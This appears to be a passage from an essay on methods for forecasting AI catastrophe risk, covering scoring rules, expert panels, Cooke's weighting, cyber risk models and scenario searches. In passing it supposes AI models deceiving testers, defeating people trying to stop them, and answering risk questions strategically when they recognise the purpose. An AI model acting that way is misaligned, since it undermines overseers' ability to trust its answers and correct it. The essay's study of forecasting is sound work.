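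The Brier score can favour people who say a disaster is impossible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that when an event is rare, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. They use a true chance of 0.1%, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. A seismologist who had ruled out an earthquake would then expect a better score than one who had said 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* advises against using the score to evaluate forecasts because it encourages forecasters to give very small or zero probabilities.

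Averaging Brier scores further distorts forecasters' incentives when they can choose their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average score of 0.09 should avoid any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. They can improve their average by answering questions about things that almost certainly won't happen.

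Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. This discourages careless certainty, but one typing error could ruin a good forecaster's record.

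The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating a small risk more than overestimating it. If the true chance is 0.01% and the forecaster says 1%, the expected extra penalty is about 0.0095, roughly a quarter of the extra penalty for saying 0.01% when the true chance is 1%. Some people want to penalize underestimates of existential risks even more, since that mistake could be fatal. Karger and colleagues object that this would reward exaggeration and damage the forecasters' credibility. If politicians ignore any risk below 1%, they argue, researchers should teach politicians about small risks instead of inflating the forecasts. This seems right, because nobody could tell a strategic exaggeration from a sincere error, and the difficulty with AI forecasts is working out which errors they contain.

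Even the better scoring rule needs a huge number of outcomes to distinguish between forecasts of rare events. Serafini and colleagues consider two forecasts for 10,000 separate places, one giving each place a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. Under either score, the data clearly favour the first forecast only if more than 12 places have earthquakes, and the second only if fewer than two do. If the first forecast is exactly right, the expected number is ten and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%, so even 10,000 outcomes would probably not settle a threefold disagreement.

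### When nobody can check the answer

No scoring rule based on outcomes can properly reward a forecast of human extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares the problem to asking employees how likely their company is to go bankrupt. If they receive a bonus for accuracy only when the company survives, they do best by saying there is no risk. Similarly, a forecaster who expects payment only if humanity survives does best by giving extinction a probability of 0%, whatever they believe. A reward due in 2100 would also motivate few people alive today.

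Forecasters can be scored on nearer events that bear on the risk of a distant catastrophe. Karger and colleagues propose rating each question by how far its answer would move forecasters' long-run estimates, divided by how much they would still disagree afterwards. A question about AI's skill at programming might score high, while one about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score close to zero. But in the 2023 debate, even the best question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

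They also want to score explanations. An explanation would gain points if people who read it then made better forecasts, and lose points if they made worse ones. This is one of the few proposals that directly target persuasive stories, because it would penalize gripping but misleading ones. It too depends on knowing the outcome, so it could work for a story about AI progress next year but not for one about the end of the century.

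Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that will never resolve. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams can learn their scores within days. If each team expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. The 2022 tournament rewarded its long-run forecasts this way.

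The method has done well on questions with known answers. Lehmann describes an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. Those paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid for matching the real outcomes. However, the superforecasters were a separate group with a reputation for being right. Participants may have treated their answers as a good guide to the truth, which is harder to do when the other team is no better than one's own. A 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, also described by Lehmann, is more encouraging for rare events. In that study, scoring people against a group's combined answer improved judgments of low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did.

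Paying people to predict others' answers can make their reports less truthful. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people earned money when their reports agreed with one another's. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and a group on fixed pay was more truthful. Such payments can also discourage people from reporting private knowledge. A person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph, but expects everyone else to write "lynx", will earn more by writing "lynx". An AI expert who has thought of a new route to disaster has the same incentive to leave it out, since the other team hasn't heard of it. If both teams have seen the same films, both may give too much weight to robot uprisings, and each will earn money for predicting the other's mistake.

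Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They plan to ask forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's, so that someone who believes 10% but expects the others to say 1% can report both. But the organisers can reward only the prediction, so the forecaster's own estimate still can't be verified.

Rewards also have a limited effect on these biases, because scoring encourages honesty and effort, and people who have them are usually honest already. Someone who overestimates a danger because it is easy to picture believes the figure they report.

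### An hour of training

Training might change what people believe before they answer. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project randomly gave some of its forecasters a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them to start with how often the event had happened in a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class. It also covered averaging several estimates, revising forecasts as news came in, and common biases. Chang and colleagues report the results using the original Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 and is double the simpler version.

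| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% to 11% |
| 2012–13 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first year has two figures because the project tried two modules, one on probability and one on scenarios. The gains are real but modest. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 54% chance would score 0.42, and one who always gave it 56% would score 0.38. Some of the gain may have come from extra effort, since trained forecasters revised their answers more often. In the third year they averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained forecasters.

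Among trained forecasters, those who said they used comparison classes were the most accurate. Kokotajlo points out that this could be because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. AI catastrophe has no obvious comparison class, and the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 debate chose different ones.

The project asked 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. According to Kokotajlo, most concerned events between a month and a year away, so the results don't directly show whether the training would help with long-range forecasts about AI. They also can't show whether it improves judgments of rare events, because even large changes in those judgments would barely affect the average scores. Correcting a hundredfold underestimate of a 1% risk would improve the original Brier score by only 0.0002, while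 the training improved it by 0.02 to 0.05.

The experiments also didn't test whether training makes people more sensitive to scope. Scope sensitivity wasn't one of the principles in the module, and Chang and colleagues list the effect of training on it as a question for future research. The superforecasters who were sensitive to the time span in the Assad question had been selected for their accuracy, so their answers can't show how an hour of training would affect other people.

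Karger and colleagues propose training forecasters specifically for existential risk. Forecasters would practise in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities, including some below 1%, and learn to tell systems that correct themselves from systems that can run out of control. The organisers could test the accuracy of even tiny probability estimates, since a computer can run the same simulated world a million times. Getting people to use the skill outside the simulation would be harder. Karger and colleagues concede that a century of research has found it difficult to make training in one subject carry over to another, even when the two differ only superficially.

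## Expert panels, risk models and scenario searches that may correct the biases

Even with a better question, each expert still imagines the catastrophe alone. Other remedies change the procedure so that experts compare their reasons, break a catastrophe into parts, or search for overlooked scenarios before anyone gives a probability.

### Delphi and IDEA panels

In a Delphi panel, a coordinator sends experts the same questions, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The coordinator then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and asks them to answer again. After two or three rounds, the coordinator reports the combined answer and how much disagreement remains. Saeri and colleagues, who used this method to rate 24 AI risks, expected anonymity to reduce the pressure to agree with high-status colleagues. They also expected the exchange of reasons to clear up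 disagreements that came only from reading a definition differently.

The Delphi method has a fairly good record on ordinary questions. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi panels with a simple average of people's separate answers. The panels did better in twelve, worse in two and equally well in two.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation to the Delphi method and asks for a range as well as a best guess. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, describe how to run it:

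1. Each expert investigates the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means.
3. Each expert privately estimates all four numbers again.
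4. An analyst aggregates the final answers mathematically, so the experts never have to agree.

Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider how they could be wrong in each direction before settling on a number, and earlier research found that this format reduces overconfidence. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and how warm the water would get. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and later compared the answers with what happened. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. But participants could start from figures gathered over years of reef monitoring, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past figures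 to start from.

Neither method removes an error that everyone on the panel shares, and discussion may only make the experts more confident in it. Roger Cooke has collected decades of expert forecasts with known answers. His *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well a panel performed. So if a Delphi panel converges on a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, its agreement is poor evidence that the figure is right.

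### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's own remedy, known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the researchers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

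Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The calibration score starts from the gap between the expected share of true answers in each bin, p, and the actual share, s, over N questions:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong. The information score rewards narrow ranges. If r is the share of the whole scale that each bin covers, it is:

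information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. In the invented example below, three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same range for every question, with 50 in the middle.

| Expert | Low and high values | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
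|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 25% |
| B | 30 and 70 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 75% |
| C | 40 and 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.4% |

The truth fell outside C's range six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once, even though C sounds the most precise. Suppose the three experts then put the probability of a new event at 1%, 2% and 20%. The plain average is 7.7%, and the weighted average is 1.8%. In practice the model usually also drops anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, which would remove C.

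Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, checked Cooke's model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, against 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 such questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of this kind for using the same score to set the weights and to judge the methods, which may have favoured Cooke's model.

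Cooke and his co-authors partly addressed that objection by also measuring how far each method's middle value was from the truth, which the weights don't reward. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as pooling everyone's full range of uncertainty with equal weights. So most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were, since errors were about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, the true number was 200, and both ways of pooling came quite close to it.

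Luck can't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the experts had been equally skilled, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three-quarters of the experts also failed a standard statistical test of calibration, so there is reason to distrust narrow ranges from anyone who hasn't been tested.

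### Why AI catastrophe lacks good test questions

Researchers could ask AI experts to estimate how many security incidents companies reported last year, or how often a new model deceived its testers. The answers would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow, but would be much less useful for identifying who can judge whether a deceptive AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-run risk, so weighting people by that accuracy would have favoured neither high nor low estimates.

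Good test questions must also have answers the experts haven't seen. AI researchers follow published results closely, and companies hold many of the unpublished ones. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for unpublished measurements, so AI companies could supply results from their own safety tests before release.

The classical model also counts each miss as a separate failure, even though many AI questions, like the tournament's benchmark questions, share an underlying cause. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, the usual calibration score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions about AI benchmarks would therefore help less than adding questions about different things, such as how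 quickly regulators act or how often companies fix security flaws.

Even perfect test questions would mainly correct overconfidence. An expert could give well-calibrated ranges for the results of every safety test and still give the same probability of catastrophe by 2050 as by 2100.

### Dividing a catastrophe into parts

A risk model replaces one large judgment with several smaller ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for one kind of cyberattack, such as ransomware against small companies or sabotage of a large power facility. Each model multiplies four factors:

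yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $50 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, which might not sound alarming, the damage rises to about $104 million.

Murray and colleagues also split an attack's chance of success into steps. They selected the steps each attack needs from a public catalogue of 14 things attackers do, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They then asked for the probability of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before. Experts first checked the figures for a world without useful AI, and a panel then estimated how the figures would change if AI could solve increasingly hard hacking problems. A computer drew many combinations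 of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

This procedure makes it hard to forget a necessary step, and it exposes assumptions that a single percentage would hide. Murray and colleagues state, for example, that their models leave out new defences and assume attackers can get round an AI's safeguards. A critic who thinks defenders will adapt can add defences to the model and see how much the total falls. The computer also does the multiplication, so nobody has to grasp intuitively the difference between a thousand attacks and a million.

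A risk model still needs sensible estimates from experts. Nine cybersecurity specialists used the IDEA protocol to estimate the factors for the ransomware model. One gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability, which looks like scope insensitivity, although that expert may have believed that AI ability didn't affect the factor. Another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, and seems to have overlooked that baseline. The specialists disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, where scope matters most.

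### The attack that nobody modelled

A risk model gives no probability to a route to harm that its builders left out. Murray and colleagues started with five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and seven kinds of attack, which makes 140 combinations. They revised the list of attacks with experts and cut the combinations to nine scenarios, favouring those common in the past and removing any that seemed unrealistic, added little risk from AI or duplicated another. This selection is sensible if the aim is to help companies prepare for likely attacks, but for catastrophes it brings back the bias towards events that people can remember.

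Multiplying the number of past attacks by the effect of AI works poorly for new kinds of attack, even when someone thinks of them. If amateur hackers have never attacked a uranium plant, the estimate is zero no matter how much AI would help them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely novel threats need a different approach. They also warn that experts find it hard to judge rare, enormous losses intuitively, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

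*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such gaps. Participants suggested that many current models may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they add up only the scenarios somebody chose. A lower bound can show that a danger is worth acting on, but not that an AI system is safe. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are sound, because a model that exaggerates each of them could overstate the overall risk.

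Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily help. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten factors has 45. Most models treat the factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. As with the cooling systems at Browns Ferry, ignoring such links can make a disaster look much less likely than it is. Estimating all the links would require more guesses from experts. Attackers and defenders also keep adapting to each other, so a detailed model can soon be out of date.

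The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model is right when no catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of the model. For example, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI, measure how much more they achieve than novices without it, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. Modellers can also vary each number in the model to see which ones change the conclusion.

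Another proposal is to build several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one safety measure would prevent more of it than another, which may be all a government needs to know. Using several models is most useful when separate teams choose their own scenarios, because models that omit the same scenarios can all give the same wrong answer.

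### Language models as experts

Good panels are hard to recruit and demand a lot of work from their members. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A single risk model could require 50 estimates from each person, with a range and reasons for every one. For the eight risk models the panel did not cover, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts.

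On the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the difference grew when the factors were multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes estimated a lower risk when the attacker's AI could solve harder problems, which is incoherent because the instructions said that the attacker's AI could solve all the easier ones too. The humans' estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the problems, but the humans had seen all the problems together, which may have prompted them to be consistent.

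In two of the nine models, AI assistance appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI's estimates reflecting the possibility that current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. The original ranges also allowed for a small chance of very large losses, which is the part that matters for catastrophic risk. The AI often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges that left out these losses and so lowered the average.

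Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were divided about using language models in this way. The models could help because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and a model can produce thousands of estimates at little cost. Several studies have found that such estimates correlate well with those of human experts, but this doesn't show that either is right. The estimates also depend on the model's training data, which probably include more stories of AI disaster, and more dismissals of them, than any person has read. Asking AI to assess the danger of AI is circular, and a capable system might recognise the purpose of the question and answer strategically. Politicians may not trust the result even if it is accurate.

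Newer AI models are better forecasters than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Researchers can also test language models on far more questions than a person would answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to several language models and found that it gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though it didn't come first on every measure. The method would help researchers choose between AI forecasters on ordinary questions, but they still lack suitable questions about AI catastrophe for testing either machines or people.

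For now, language models are probably more useful for critiquing human experts' models than for providing probability estimates. A researcher can ask a language model to find missing steps in an expert's model and check each suggestion without trusting any probability it gives.

### Searching for more scenarios

Some methods are meant to find missing scenarios before anyone builds a model. The simplest is to have people write their own lists of scenarios before they talk to each other, so that one person's vivid idea doesn't direct everyone else's attention. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants each submitted issues and scored the collected list privately and anonymously, then discussed the issues and scored them again.

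There is good evidence that people produce more ideas working separately than in a group. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with the same number of people working alone, whose ideas the researchers then combined. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. Most participants were students solving everyday problems, and more ideas doesn't necessarily mean more ideas that matter.

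People can also start from the disaster and work backwards. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened than when it was only a possibility. Certainty mattered more than whether they imagined looking back on the event. For AI, Jackson and colleagues describe a method that traces paths in both directions, forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harm to what made it possible. Someone who starts with "the water supply has failed in fifty cities" may think of routes they would miss by starting with a list of AI's abilities.

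Systematic combination relies less on inspiration. Murray and colleagues listed every attacker with every target and every kind of attack, which produced combinations that no one would have thought of unprompted. The weak point is the filter that then rejects some of these combinations. Experts could test the filter by examining a random dozen of the rejected combinations in detail. If two or three turned out to be serious, the filter would be too strict.

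### Allowing for causes that nobody listed

No search finds everything, so forecasters should set aside some probability for unlisted causes. When the listed causes of catastrophe add up to 4%, the total is 5% if the list covers four-fifths of the risk and 8% if it covers only half. The students and mechanics who used shortened fault trees put far too little under "all other problems", so forecasters shouldn't just guess this probability.

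Comparing two independent lists of routes to disaster can help estimate how many routes both lists miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and ten routes are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it may have found about half of all the routes there are, which would make 30. The teams have 25 different routes between them, so about five are missing. This estimate will be too low if some routes are hard for anyone to imagine, since both teams will tend to miss the same ones. It also doesn't measure how probable the routes are.

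Researchers could also take cyber risk forecasts from ten years ago and measure what share of the damage since then came from attacks the forecasts had listed. If the old lists had covered 60% of the damage, a forecaster would have some basis for the size of the reserve for unlisted scenarios, though AI catastrophe could be harder to foresee than ordinary hacking.

### Better probabilities or just higher ones?

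Support theory and the experiments on imagination both suggest that finding more scenarios tends to raise estimates, whether or not the risk is high. If a panel's estimate rises from 3% to 8% after a day of thinking up possible disasters, the panel may have corrected an omission, or the exercise may have led it to overestimate the risk.

Organisers could reduce this problem by spending as much time on ways AI could turn out well as on ways it could go badly, including ways people could notice and stop a disaster. They could also have one group search for scenarios and another estimate the probabilities after reading a plain summary of both lists. A third group could estimate the total probability without seeing either list, which would show how much the lists had changed the answer.

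Researchers can tell whether a change in forecasts is an improvement only by using questions with known outcomes. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training improved short-range forecasts, so thinking through scenarios doesn't necessarily make people worse forecasters. But nobody seems to have tested whether premortems or longer lists improve forecasts of rare disasters.

| Remedy | Bias it targets | Evidence in general | Evidence on AI risk |
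|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Misread questions, deference to colleagues | Beat simple averaging in 12 of 16 comparisons | Used to rate 24 risks; accuracy unknown |
| IDEA protocol | Overconfidence, misread questions | Groups beat most individuals on 14 reef questions | Nine experts, one ransomware model; accuracy unknown |
| Cooke's classical model | Overconfidence | Beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies | No known use; suitable test questions are scarce |
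| Risk model | Forgotten conditions, neglect of scale | Long used in nuclear and aerospace safety | Nine cyber models; novel attacks left out |
| Language models as experts | None directly, but they make large panels cheap | Several match superforecasters on short-range questions | Close to humans on probabilities, lower on quantities |
| Separate listing | Fixing on the first vivid idea | More ideas in 18 of 22 experiments | Untested |
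| Assumed failure | Failure to imagine causes | More reasons; effect on accuracy unclear | Untested |
| Systematic combination | Overlooked combinations | Little direct evidence | 140 starting combinations, nine modelled |
| Reserve for unlisted causes | Treating a list as complete | People put too little under "other" | Untested |
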